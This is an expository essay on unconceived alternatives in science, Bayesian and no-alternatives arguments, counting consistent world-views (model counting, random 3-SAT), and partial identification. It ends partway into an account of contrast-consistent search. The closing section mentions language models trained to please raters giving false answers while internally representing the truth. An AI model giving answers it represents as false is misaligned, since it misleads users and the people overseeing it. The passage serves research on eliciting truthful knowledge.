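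Galton called all the hereditary particles, or germs, in a newly fertilised egg the *stirp*. He thought that a few of them develop into the body and have little further part in heredity, while the rest stay latent and give rise to the next generation's reproductive cells. He used this to explain why gout can skip a generation. If nearly all of a man's gout germs develop in his own body, he passes too few to his son to cause the disease, but they multiply in the son while latent and reach the grandson in large numbers.

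Galton therefore had the idea that Darwin missed, but Stanford argues that Galton missed two others, according to Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. One is that hereditary material need not itself turn into the organs it encodes. In modern genetics, a gene guides the building of a nose as a recipe guides the baking of a cake, and the cell still has the gene afterwards. The other is that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on other units. Stanford seems a bit harsh on this second point, since Galton did think that germs competed for each place in the body, and that a germ's position at a critical moment could decide whether it won.

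Weismann set out his theory in *The Germ-Plasm*, an 1892 book discussed by Zou. He held that reproductive cells contain a substance, the germ-plasm, that carries hereditary information. To explain how one egg gives rise to cells as different as those of skin and liver, he proposed that the germ-plasm breaks up as the embryo grows, so that different cells end up with different parts of it. It did not occur to him that every cell might keep a complete copy and use only some of it, which is what nearly all cells do.

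### Stanford's general argument

Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, calls this pattern the most substantial threat to scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true. His argument goes as follows:

1. Scientists often support a theory about things far beyond everyday perception by ruling out its rivals.
2. This is reliable only if they have thought of all the serious rivals.
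3. In the past they repeatedly had not. Theories that scientists later accepted already fitted the earlier evidence, but nobody had thought of them.
4. Today's scientists are probably in the same position.
5. We should therefore use today's theories about such things without believing that they are true.

Stanford calls this situation "recurrent, transient" underdetermination. Because it is transient, his argument does not depend on rivals that make exactly the same predictions. It is recurrent because each time scientists settle one such question, there is probably another rival that nobody has thought of.

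The rivals in Stanford's examples are also serious, unlike Descartes's demon, because scientists went on to accept them. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination, he concedes that today's theories are much better supported than any rival scientists have actually produced.

The *pessimistic induction* is an older argument that because many successful theories of the past were false, today's probably are too. One can reply that today's theories are much more successful. But Stanford's argument is about the people who think up the theories, and the greater success of today's theories does not show that scientists have become better at thinking of alternatives.

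### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen, the constructive empiricist, had made a more general objection in his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, aimed at *inference to the best explanation*. In this kind of inference, people think of several hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and conclude that the top one is probably true. But the top one, he argued, may be only the best of a bad lot. He thought everyone really believes that "many theories, perhaps never yet formulated" explain the evidence at least as well as the best available one.

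Suppose scientists have thought of three hypotheses, and there is a 0.6 probability that none of them is true. The claim that none is true is called the *catch-all hypothesis*.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| None of these (the catch-all) | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.150 |

If the scientists compare only the hypotheses they have thought of, the probability of A is 0.100 ÷ 0.110, or about 0.91. If they include the catch-all, it is 0.100 ÷ 0.260, or about 0.38. That is nearly double the probability of 0.2 that A had before the evidence, but A is still more likely false than true.

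The figure of 0.25 is the hard one to justify. It is the average probability that all the unconsidered hypotheses give to the evidence, weighted by their priors. To calculate it, the scientists would need to know what those hypotheses are and what each predicts. For example, one unknown theory with a prior of 0.1 might make the evidence certain, while the others, with a combined prior of 0.5, give it a probability of 0.1. The average is then (0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.25, and the unknown theory is as probable as A.

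The result depends heavily on this figure:

| Probability of the evidence under the catch-all | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.14 |

Mayo doubted that scientists could supply this kind of figure for Dorling's calculation. They need it to say how probable A is. But A is twenty times as probable as B in every row, so they can compare the hypotheses they have without knowing anything about the catch-all.

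### Whether good rankings need true beliefs

The philosopher Peter Lipton replied that van Fraassen's position is unstable. The bad-lot objection allows that scientists can reliably rank the hypotheses they have, and denies only that they have reason to expect the truth to be among them. But scientists rank hypotheses using background beliefs, for example about how instruments work, and the rankings are reliable only if most of those beliefs are true. Scientists got many of these beliefs by choosing the best of the hypotheses they had thought of at the time. So if they rank reliably, the truth must often have been among the hypotheses they considered.

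Galton's rabbits show the limits of Lipton's reply. Galton was right to rank his theory above pangenesis, and to do so he needed true beliefs about blood and breeding but no knowledge of genes. Reliable rankings in a new field depend on true beliefs borrowed from older ones, but that does not show that the new field has a good set of candidate theories. A constructive empiricist could add that the borrowed beliefs only have to be right about what people can observe. Lipton's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that scientists never consider true theories, but it would not have made Galton's theory any more likely to be true.

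### What Darwin's critics thought

Novick and Scholl question whether biologists accept theories in the way Stanford describes. Darwin was privately confident about pangenesis. He told his friend Joseph Hooker that if the theory was now stillborn, it would reappear one day, "begotten by some other father". But other biologists were not convinced. George Henry Lewes granted that the theory brought together a great many facts, but objected that nobody had shown any of its elements to be real. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns: whether gemmules exist, collect in the right places, develop properly and multiply.

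These critics followed what Novick and Scholl call the *vera causa* (true cause) ideal. Under this ideal, biologists should believe in a cause only if they have evidence, beyond its ability to explain the effect, that it exists and can produce that effect. Mayo similarly demands separate evidence that an excuse is true. Later geneticists met the *vera causa* ideal by tracing inherited differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

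If Novick and Scholl are right, Stanford has shown that Darwin was overconfident, but not that biologists in general were. Their reply is strong for genetics, where experimenters can alter the material and see what happens to the offspring. It helps much less with dark energy, which no one can alter, and Novick and Scholl claim to defend realism only about biology.

### How many alternatives are there?

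Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber objected in 2008 that Stanford's evidence is about individual scientists. Stanford's three cases come from a period of about 25 years when few people worked on heredity, and other scientists soon thought of what each man had missed. Galton, for example, had a common-cause theory within seven years of Darwin publishing pangenesis. Many scientists with plenty of time may find alternatives that each would overlook alone.

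Stanford answers that the serious alternatives may be endless, in which case more time would not exhaust them. He has also argued that peer review, professional training and large projects make modern scientists more conservative than Victorian gentlemen who funded their own research. That may be so, but it weakens his induction, because it implies that past and present science differ in ways that matter.

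Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford has no evidence that there are so many unconceived alternatives. People may be bad at thinking of alternatives, but that does not show that alternatives usually exist, just as being bad at spotting tigers does not show that there are usually tigers nearby. Ruhmkorff also argues that the historical cases are a biased sample. Stanford looks at successive theories of the same thing, so all but the latest are bound to look false today. The latest is not evidence for either side, because nobody knows whether it has a rival that no one has thought of.

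Suppose there were only four serious theories of heredity and biologists discovered them one at a time, with the true one last. The historical record would look just as Stanford describes, with each of the first three theories giving way to one nobody had thought of. But the biologists would now have the right theory, and each past failure would have brought them closer to it. The record is therefore compatible with many undiscovered alternatives or only a few, so Stanford's own argument suffers from underdetermination.

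Ruhmkorff admits that this does not rule out unknown rivals to today's theories, and that realists need to give some reason to think there are none. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), he argues that scientists may get such evidence in the long run. Until then, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Hylke Jellema, in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives* (2024), argues that a jury should not convict if it has good reason to believe that there are plausible scenarios nobody has thought of. This seems a sensible standard for science too. The mere possibility of such a scenario does not justify doubt, but there can be good reason to doubt before anyone has described the scenario.

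The realist Anjan Chakravartty called Stanford's argument a red herring, because realists can limit their belief to the parts of a theory likely to survive in its successors, including successors nobody has yet imagined. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, replies that unconceived alternatives still matter because they explain why science falls short when it does.

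Stanford asks how anyone could pick out the lasting parts of a theory in advance. The history of heredity suggests that this is hard, since Darwin and Galton might well have each kept the wrong part of his own theory. Later biologists kept Darwin's idea that parents pass on material particles, some of which have no visible effect for generations, but dropped his idea that the particles come from all over the body. Yet Darwin told Galton that he put more weight every year on the effects of use and disuse, which was his reason for wanting particles from all over the body. Galton wrote that we may "rest assured" that each unit of the body grows from its own germ, and that part of his theory turned out to be wrong.

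Another way to limit the alternatives is to count only theories with virtues such as simplicity and a good fit with accepted science. Richard Boyd argued that few theories would pass. But Tulodziecki (2025) points out that in real scientific controversies all the serious contenders have such virtues, which is partly why scientists take them seriously. She concludes that the virtues can sometimes break a tie, but only case by case. If so, a theory's virtues give us little reason to think that an unknown rival would lack them.

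### When a failed search is evidence

If scientists look hard for an alternative and find none, that seems to be some evidence that there is none. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, works out how much. Let *a* be the probability, before the search, that a theory has no serious rival that fits the evidence equally well. Let *s* be the probability that scientists would have found such a rival by now if there were one. If they have found none, the probability that there is none becomes

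a ÷ [a + (1 − a)(1 − s)]

If *a* is 0.2, a search with a 50% chance of success raises it to 0.33, one with a 90% chance to 0.71, and one with a 99% chance to 0.96. If *a* is 0.01, the 99% search raises it only to 0.50.

Dellsén argues that *s* depends on facts about the scientists, such as how long they have worked with the theory and how their community is organised. Stanford's induction may therefore hold for recent theories that few people have examined, but fail for old ones that many people have tried to replace. This is a better reply than a general defence of science because it gives us a reason to trust some theories more than others.

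Its weak point is that *s* is hard to estimate. Newton's theory of gravity was about 170 years old when Le Verrier announced the problem with Mercury, and another 56 years passed before Einstein solved it. An estimate of 0.99 for *s* in 1900 would have been badly wrong, although there are far more physicists now.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove a more general result. They were thinking of theories such as string theory, an attempt to describe all particles and forces together that no present experiment can test. They ask whether a failed search for alternatives can make it more probable that a theory is empirically adequate, and show that it does if five conditions hold:

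- The search is relevant to the theory only through the number of alternatives. Someone who knew the number would learn nothing more about the theory from the search.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
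- There are at least two numbers of alternatives that are both possible, and the smaller makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely.

For the proof, let yᵢ be the probability that there are i alternatives, tᵢ the probability that the theory is adequate if there are, and fᵢ the probability that the search then fails, averaged over how difficult the problem might be. The probability that the theory is adequate and the search fails, minus the product of their separate probabilities, equals

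½ Σ yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of i and k. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket is negative, and if i is larger, neither is positive. Each product is therefore zero or more, and the last condition makes at least one of them more than zero. So a failed search always raises the probability that the theory is adequate.

The result holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we are not certain that there are. This sounds surprising, since infinitely many curves pass through three points, but Dawid and colleagues count two theories as the same if they differ only in the value of a parameter or make the same predictions.

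However, the theorem does not determine how much the probability rises. Suppose there are either no alternatives or four. With none, the theory is certainly adequate, and with four it has a one-in-five chance. If there are four, the search fails 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% when it is hard, and both are equally likely at the start.

| Prior probability of no alternatives | Theory is adequate: before → after | Problem is hard: before → after |
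|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 → 0.35 | 0.50 → 0.83 |

If nobody finds an alternative, someone who started out expecting alternatives should conclude mainly that the problem is hard. Dawid and colleagues make the same point, and say the argument is significant only if the failure to find alternatives is stronger evidence for the theory than for the difficulty of the problem.

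In an empiricist note, Philippe van Basshuysen objects that the argument's proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept that such evidence counts. The objection has some force, since the proof's conditions link the number of alternatives to the theory's success from the start. But the conditions are modest, and a critic should say which one is false.

Tushar Menon objects that the no alternatives argument makes a significant difference only with implausible priors for the number of alternatives. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid answers that the priors it needs are reasonable in a successful field of research. If earlier theories in the field have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and there may be few alternatives to the next one.

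The argument's strength therefore depends on a field's record of success. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed there was no alternative to the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass. Their field had a long record of successful predictions, and in 2012 they found the Higgs particle. Weismann likewise thought the germ-plasm had to break up, because he could conceive of no other way for cells to become different. But no theory of heredity had yet succeeded, so he had little reason to expect that he would have thought of an alternative if there was one.

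## Counting the world-views that survive a set of constraints

Nobody knows how many serious alternatives a scientific theory has, so Dawid and his colleagues had to assume probabilities for the number. When people write down all the statements and consistency constraints in advance, they can often count the world-views that satisfy them.

Take ten pairs of statements such as "the bird is a swan" and "the bird is not a swan". There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to call the twenty statements true or false. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which leaves two options per pair, so 2^10 = 1,024 world-views survive. Other small cases are just as easy to count:

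- *Multiple choice.* Ten questions have four suggested answers each, and no two answers to the same question can both be true. Each question then has five options, because all four answers may be false. That leaves 5^10 = 9,765,625 of 2^40 (about 10^12).
- *A chain of implications.* The statements are that a tree is taller than 1 metre, taller than 2 metres, and so on up to 20. Each one implies the one before it, so a world-view is settled by the point where the true statements stop. With n statements there are n + 1 such points, so 21 world-views survive here.
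- *A ranking.* Ten essays form 45 pairs, with one statement of the form "essay A is better than essay B" for each pair. If the comparisons have to fit a ranking, the survivors are the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, out of 2^45 (about 3.5 × 10^13).
- *Parity.* A parity constraint requires an even number of the statements in some group to be true, or an odd number. Once we have settled all but one of the group, the constraint settles the last, so it halves the count. Ten parity constraints on twenty statements leave 1,024 world-views if they are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others.

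We can compare these cases by measuring the counts in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is also the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that could single out any one survivor.

| Constraints | Bits at the start | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Ten negation pairs | 20 | 10 |
| Ten questions, at most one true answer each | 40 | 23.2 |
| Chain of twenty statements | 20 | 4.4 |
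| Ranking of ten essays | 45 | 21.8 |
| Ten independent parity constraints | 20 | 10 |

### Which constraints narrow the most

Some constraints forbid a larger share of the assignments than others. A negation pair or a parity constraint forbids half of them. An implication forbids a quarter, because "if A then B" fails only when A is true and B is false. "At least one of these three is true" forbids only an eighth, and the same constraint on ten statements forbids about one in a thousand.

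How much a set of constraints rules out also depends on whether they forbid the same assignments. Two neighbouring links in the chain never do, since the first fails only if their shared statement is false and the second only if it is true. Each link forbids a quarter of the assignments, so together they forbid half. This lack of overlap is why the chain's nineteen implications remove 15.6 bits, while nineteen unrelated implications would remove only 7.9.

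Rankings are the opposite case. The comparisons among any three essays must not form a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Ten essays contain 120 groups of three, and each group's rule forbids a quarter of the assignments. If the rules were unrelated, we would expect 2^45 × (3/4)^120, or about 0.04, assignments to survive. Instead 3.6 million do, because the rules overlap so much that an assignment that satisfies many of them usually satisfies the rest.

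Each checked answer is more useful when fewer world-views survive the constraints. Without constraints, checking 40 of 100 statements revealed nothing about the other 60. In the chain, asking first whether the tree is taller than 10 metres and then repeatedly halving the remaining range settles all twenty statements in at most five answers. Ranking ten essays takes at least 22 comparisons, and settling the ten negation pairs takes ten answers.

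### A world-view and its exact reverse

If a world-view satisfies the ten negation pairs, swapping "true" and "false" throughout gives another that also satisfies them, because each pair still has one true statement and one false. Similarly, reversing every comparison in a ranking turns the list upside down but keeps it consistent, as would happen if a reader always mistook the worse essay for the better.

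The survivors therefore come in opposite pairs. If one world-view is right about every statement, its reverse is wrong about every statement, and nobody can tell from the constraints which is which. Adding more pairs or essays to the constraints does not help. Checking one answer eliminates one world-view from each opposite pair, which leaves 512 of the 1,024 world-views in the first example.

The rule against circles has this symmetry because it forbids three suitably worded comparisons from being all true or all false. A parity constraint has it if and only if its group contains an even number of statements. The chain does not have it, because the only opposite pair among its survivors is "all true" and "all false".

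The constraint "These two answers cannot both be true" also breaks the symmetry, because it allows both answers to be false but not both to be true. But it lets a person reject every answer to every question without contradicting herself. If each of the ten questions has one right answer among its four, someone who rejects all forty answers is right about thirty of them, and so scores 75% without knowing anything about the subject.

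Requiring exactly one true answer per question removes that world-view and leaves 4^10 = 1,048,576. The constraint is valid only if the right answer is always on the list. If there are only two answers, the constraint makes each the negation of the other, and the symmetry returns. These weaknesses matter for Wen and colleagues' method of labeling data, which relies on such constraints.

### Random constraints

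Constraints collected from many sources do not usually form a neat pattern. Computer scientists study a random version of the problem. They start with n statements, pick three at random, and toss a coin for each to decide whether to negate it. The constraint is that at least one of the three resulting claims is true. They repeat the draw until there are r constraints per statement.

Any particular assignment breaks such a constraint with probability 1/8, since all three claims have to be false. It therefore satisfies all rn constraints with probability (7/8)^(rn), and there are 2^n assignments, so the average number of survivors is

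(2 · (7/8)^r)^n

For 100 statements and three constraints per statement, this is about 5 × 10^12 out of 2^100 (about 10^30).

| Constraints per statement | Average survivors, n = 100 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 4 | 8 million |
| 4.27 | 220,000 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 5.19 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.00002 |

If the average number of survivors tends to zero as n grows, almost every large set of constraints has none, because each set with survivors has at least one, so the fraction of such sets can't exceed the average. *Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) calls this a first moment argument. It gives an upper bound of 5.19 constraints per statement on the point where survivors disappear.

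The real threshold is close to 4.27 constraints per statement, where the average number of survivors is still large and grows with n. The average is misleading because survivors come in clusters. Changing one statement in a surviving assignment gives another survivor unless some constraint depends on that statement alone. Of the seven ways to satisfy a three-part constraint, three have exactly one true part, so with 427 constraints on 100 statements, about 183 constraints depend on a single statement. If these are spread at random, they miss about 16 of the statements. About 16 other survivors thus differ from a typical survivor in just one statement, and each of those has similar survivors of its own. A few sets of constraints with very many survivors can keep the average high while most sets have none.

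Ehud Friedgut proved that the change is sharp. As n grows, the probability that any assignment survives drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over an ever narrower range of r. He did not prove that this range settles at a fixed value of r, and for three-part constraints nobody has. The upper limit on where the drop can occur has fallen considerably. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved that almost all large sets with 4.268 constraints per statement have no survivors. The proof shows that the smallest number of constraints an assignment can break grows in proportion to n. The best lower limit is 3.52.

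The figure of about 4.267 comes from the cavity method, which physicists developed to study disordered materials. They calculate how the survivors change when one constraint is added, assuming that the statements it connects were nearly independent before. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina used the method in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method* to predict thresholds for constraints of various lengths. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014) proved in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* that the prediction is exactly right when each constraint joins enough statements, but three may not be enough. Lundow (2017) estimated from simulations in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* that the threshold for three-statement constraints is at most 4.262, slightly below the prediction. That estimate depends on an unproved assumption about how the results change with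 n, and the gap is too small to matter here.

Symmetric constraints have thresholds too. *Random k-SAT*, by Achlioptas and Moore, studies constraints that forbid a group of claims from being all true or all false. For groups of three, the rule against circular rankings has this form. The paper locates the threshold to within a constant for groups of any size. For groups of three, the average number of survivors is (2 · (3/4)^r)^n, which falls below one at about 2.4 constraints per statement. The ranking of ten essays has 120 ÷ 45 = 2.7, so random constraints of the same kind would probably have left no survivors.

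### Where the truth is

Random constraints are chosen without regard to the facts. Suppose the 100 statements are about real birds. About 37 or 38 of 300 random constraints will be false of those birds, and the chance that the true assignment satisfies all 300 is about 4 in 10^18. On average, about 5 × 10^12 assignments still survive, and every one of them is almost certainly wrong about at least one statement. So a set of rules can have many consistent world-views without being correct.

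True constraints never rule out the true assignment, so at least one assignment survives no matter how many of them are added. If someone who knows the facts generates constraints at random, discards the false ones and keeps 1,000 true ones, about four assignments survive on average. One of them is the true assignment, and the others typically differ from it in only a few of the 100 statements.

Checking consistency with these constraints can lead to the truth only because someone has already used information about the world to discard the false ones. A constraint such as "this bird is a swan, or that one is not from Sweden, or the third is black" is true only because of what the birds are like. Constraints that hold by logic alone rule out no logically possible world-view, however many we add.

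If no world-view survives, at least one constraint must be false, but this doesn't show which one. A person can then look for repairs to the set of constraints, and the number of these can also grow exponentially.

### Why counting is hard

In the small examples, the constraints either fall into separate groups or follow a regular pattern. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) gives the example of four statements and two constraints, "a or b" and "c or d". Each constraint allows three combinations, and they share no statements, so 3 × 3 = 9 combinations survive. If we add "b or c", we can no longer just multiply. We have to check cases, and the new constraint excludes only one of the nine, in which a and d alone are true. With hundreds of overlapping constraints, the number of cases can double with each new statement.

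Logicians call a surviving assignment a model, so computer scientists call this task model counting. In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined #P (pronounced "sharp P"), a class of counting problems in which it is easy to check whether any one item belongs in the count. Model counting is among the hardest problems in the class. It is at least as hard as finding out whether any assignment survives, because a count above zero means that at least one does.

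Counting the world-views that survive can be hard even when it is easy to tell whether any do. If every constraint joins only two claims, we can read "a or b" as "if a is false, b is true", guess whether one claim is true, follow the implications, and switch the guess if they lead to a contradiction. This quickly shows whether any world-view survives, but nobody knows a quick way to count the survivors. According to *Probabilistic Generating Circuits* (2024), Valiant's theorem about matchings gives another case. It is easy to find out whether a group of workers can fill an equal number of jobs, each doing a job they are able to do, but hard to count the ways.

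Seinosuke Toda proved an even stronger result in 1989, which Shaw and Meel mention in *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024). Anyone who could get a single count instantly could quickly solve every problem in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a large family that includes many problems thought to be much harder than finding one survivor.

Until recently, most computer scientists also believed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which implies that the time needed to decide whether any world-view survives a set of three-part constraints grows exponentially with the number of statements. In October 2026 two papers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, refuted it with algorithms that even count the survivors in less than exponential time. The algorithms have no practical use yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves the Anthropic algorithm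 and calculates that, with one constraint per statement, the improved version would overtake the best older methods at about 2^420 constraints, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

### How programs count

Exact counting programs fix the value of one statement at a time. When the remaining constraints fall into separate groups, the programs count the ways to satisfy each group and multiply the counts. They store each count to reuse if the same group appears again. This works well when the constraints are connected in a loose, tree-like way.

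An approximate counter called ApproxMC uses parity constraints instead, and the ranking of ten essays shows how:

1. It adds random parity constraints, each of which roughly halves the number of survivors. After 16 of them, about 3,628,800 ÷ 65,536 = 55 rankings are left.
2. It lists the rankings that are left one by one. Suppose it finds 53.
3. It multiplies by 2^16 and gets 53 × 65,536 = 3,473,408, which is about 4% too low.
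4. It repeats this with new random constraints and takes the median of the results.

The total isn't known in advance, so the program searches for how many random parity constraints it needs to leave few enough survivors to list. Each constraint keeps any given survivor with probability 1/2, independently of whether it keeps any particular other one. The standard deviation of the number left is therefore at most the square root of its average, here about 7. Declaring 16 comparisons true instead would not work, because they might contradict one another and leave no survivors, or follow from one another and leave far too many.

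Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, used a computer to check the proof that ApproxMC is as accurate as promised. They also wrote a program that checks individual runs, and it confirmed 84.7% of the runs they tested. They found small flaws in the original analysis and several previously unreported bugs, including slightly biased random bits.

Shaw and Meel tried six counters on 2,262 real problems from fields such as cryptography and power networks, with an hour for each. They set ApproxMC to come within a factor of 1.8 of the right count with a probability of at least 80%. On the 1,080 problems that required counting all survivors, ApproxMC finished 715 and the best exact counter finished 811. On the other 1,182, where only some of the statements matter for the count, ApproxMC finished 1,041 and the next best counter finished 434. Using the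 best counter for each problem would have solved 2,106 of the 2,262.

Exact counters have improved since. Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, report that their program Ganak2 solved 1,121 of 1,600 competition problems within an hour, compared with 1,032 for the previous best. So counting is often practical even though it is hard in theory, but Ganak2 did not solve about three in ten of these problems in the time allowed.

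### Degrees of belief

People are often unsure, and may think, for example, that a statement is 70% likely to be true. Requiring these degrees of belief to fit together doesn't narrow the options further, because the coherent degrees of belief are exactly the weighted averages of the surviving world-views.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained coherence in terms of bets. Someone's beliefs are coherent if nobody can offer her a set of bets that she considers individually fair but that together lose her money in every surviving world-view. A fair bet with stake c on a statement she believes to degree b pays her c(1 − b) if the statement is true and costs her cb if it is false. Her gain in both cases is c(v − b), where v is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

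Suppose her beliefs are a weighted average of the survivors. For each statement, the average of v with the same weights is b, so the average of c(v − b) is zero. Her total winnings therefore also average zero, and she cannot lose in every survivor.

Now suppose that her beliefs are not a weighted average of the survivors. Each survivor can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each statement, 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The weighted averages fill a solid shape with the survivors at its corners, and her beliefs are a point outside it. A flat surface can always separate that point from the shape, and the direction of the surface gives a stake for each statement. Together, these stakes lose her money in every survivor.

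Suppose a reader is 70% sure that essay A is better than B, 70% sure that B is better than C, and 70% sure that C is better than A. Any two of these beliefs are coherent together, but all three are not. Every ranking makes one or two of the three statements true, so coherent probabilities for them must add up to between 1 and 2, and hers add up to 2.1. If she pays 70 cents for a $1 bet on each, she spends $2.10 and gets back at most $2.

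A weighted average can put all its weight on one survivor, so someone who is certain of any consistent world-view is coherent, even if all of it is false. By the reversal symmetry, a person who is 99% sure of the wrong statement in every negation pair is as coherent as one who is 99% sure of the right one, if the ten pairs are the only constraints. Giving every survivor equal weight treats the two statements in each pair alike, but it leaves a person 50% sure of every statement.

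### What follows without choosing a world-view

Some conclusions hold in every surviving world-view, so we can reach them without choosing among the world-views. Suppose that either Ann or Ben took the car, but not both, and that neither could have taken it unless the garage was unlocked. Two world-views survive, one for each suspect. The garage was unlocked in both, so if the constraints are true, it was unlocked in fact. But if Carla had a key and nobody considered her, the garage may have been locked.

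We can find statements that hold in every surviving world-view without counting or listing the survivors. For example, we can add to the constraints the claim that the garage was locked and check whether any world-view survives. If none does, the garage was unlocked in every world-view that met the original constraints. Similarly, the consistent answers to a query on a contradictory database are those that hold in every repair of the database.

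When every surviving world-view has an opposite that also survives, no single statement has the same truth value in all of them. For example, someone who knows only that ten essays have a ranking can't conclude that any particular essay is better than another. She can only draw conditional conclusions, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Economists do something similar with quantities. Charles Manski calls a quantity *partially identified* if the data and the assumptions narrow it down to a range but not to a single value. In the simplest case, some of the data are missing. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, 800 answer, and 60% of those say yes. If the other 200 would all have said no, the true share is 48%, and if they would all have said yes, it is 68%. Asking 100,000 people would not narrow this range if a fifth of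 them still refused to answer, because the range is as wide as the share of missing answers.

Stronger assumptions can narrow the range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the example of three doctors whose records put their patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The first range is the narrowest, but removing it would not change the result, which depends, as with the rankings, on how the constraints overlap. The new range also depends on assuming that the patients are alike, and according to Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

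A range is often enough for making a decision. Suppose that a health service has to choose between treatment A, with a survival rate between 0.5 and 0.6, and treatment B, with a rate between 0.3 and 0.9. It could use one of these rules:

- *Maximin* picks the treatment with the better worst case. That is A, since 0.5 is more than 0.3.
- *Minimax regret* looks at how much worse a choice could turn out than the alternative. Choosing A could cost up to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and choosing B up to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so this rule picks B.
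- *Expected welfare* requires a probability for each possible pair of survival rates, which the service may have no good basis for.

If the service can give different patients different treatments, the minimax-regret choice is to give B to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, of them and A to the rest. The service then loses at most about 0.17, whichever treatment turns out to be better, compared with at most 0.3 if everyone gets B.

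Manski recommends the same approach for climate policy. Several dozen groups of scientists run their own climate models, and nobody has been able to show which is best. Manski and his colleagues treated each credible model as possibly correct and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, rather than averaging the models' projections into one, as is common.

He offers this as an alternative to choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, and he says he knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler theories are more likely to be true. It avoids that choice, but the health service still has to choose between the rules, and maximin and minimax regret recommended different treatments. Even a single rule may not settle which treatment to choose. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that when decisions are based on a sample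 of patients, several different ways of using the data often have the same maximum regret.

The approach also requires a list of everything that might be true, and Manski acknowledges that it does not address Stanford's unconceived alternatives. The range from 0.5 to 0.6 is reliable only if the doctors' patients are alike, just as we can be certain the garage was unlocked only if Ann and Ben were the only suspects.

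## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth inside a language model

Ten statements and their negations leave 1,024 consistent world-views, so the rule that exactly one of each pair is true is not enough to identify the right one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) hoped the rule would work better inside a language model. They searched among the properties of a text that the model represents internally, instead of all possible labelings, and expected few of these properties besides truth to obey the rule.

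A language model that imitates human writing will repeat common misconceptions, and one that developers train to please human raters may make errors that the raters miss. But truth helps to predict text, so a language model may represent it internally even when its answers are false. Burns and colleagues looked for this representation in the *activations*, the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text. Their method uses no human answers, so it might also work on questions that people cannot answer.

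### How the method works

The method, *contrast-consistent search* or CCS, has four steps:

1. Write each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". This is a *contrast pair*. For "Are cats mammals?", the text ending in "Yes" is right and the text ending in "No" is wrong.
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each, typically a list of a thousand or more numbers.
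3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract the result from each of them. Do the same separately for the "No" texts. Without this step, called normalization, the most obvious difference between the two groups would be the last word.
4. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations and gives each text a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is right.

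The probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here φ(x) is the list of normalized activations for text x, θ is the list of weights, and b is one more adjustable number. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible on average. With x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text, they are

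- consistency loss: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence loss: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so there is also a confidence loss, which is small only when one of the two is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

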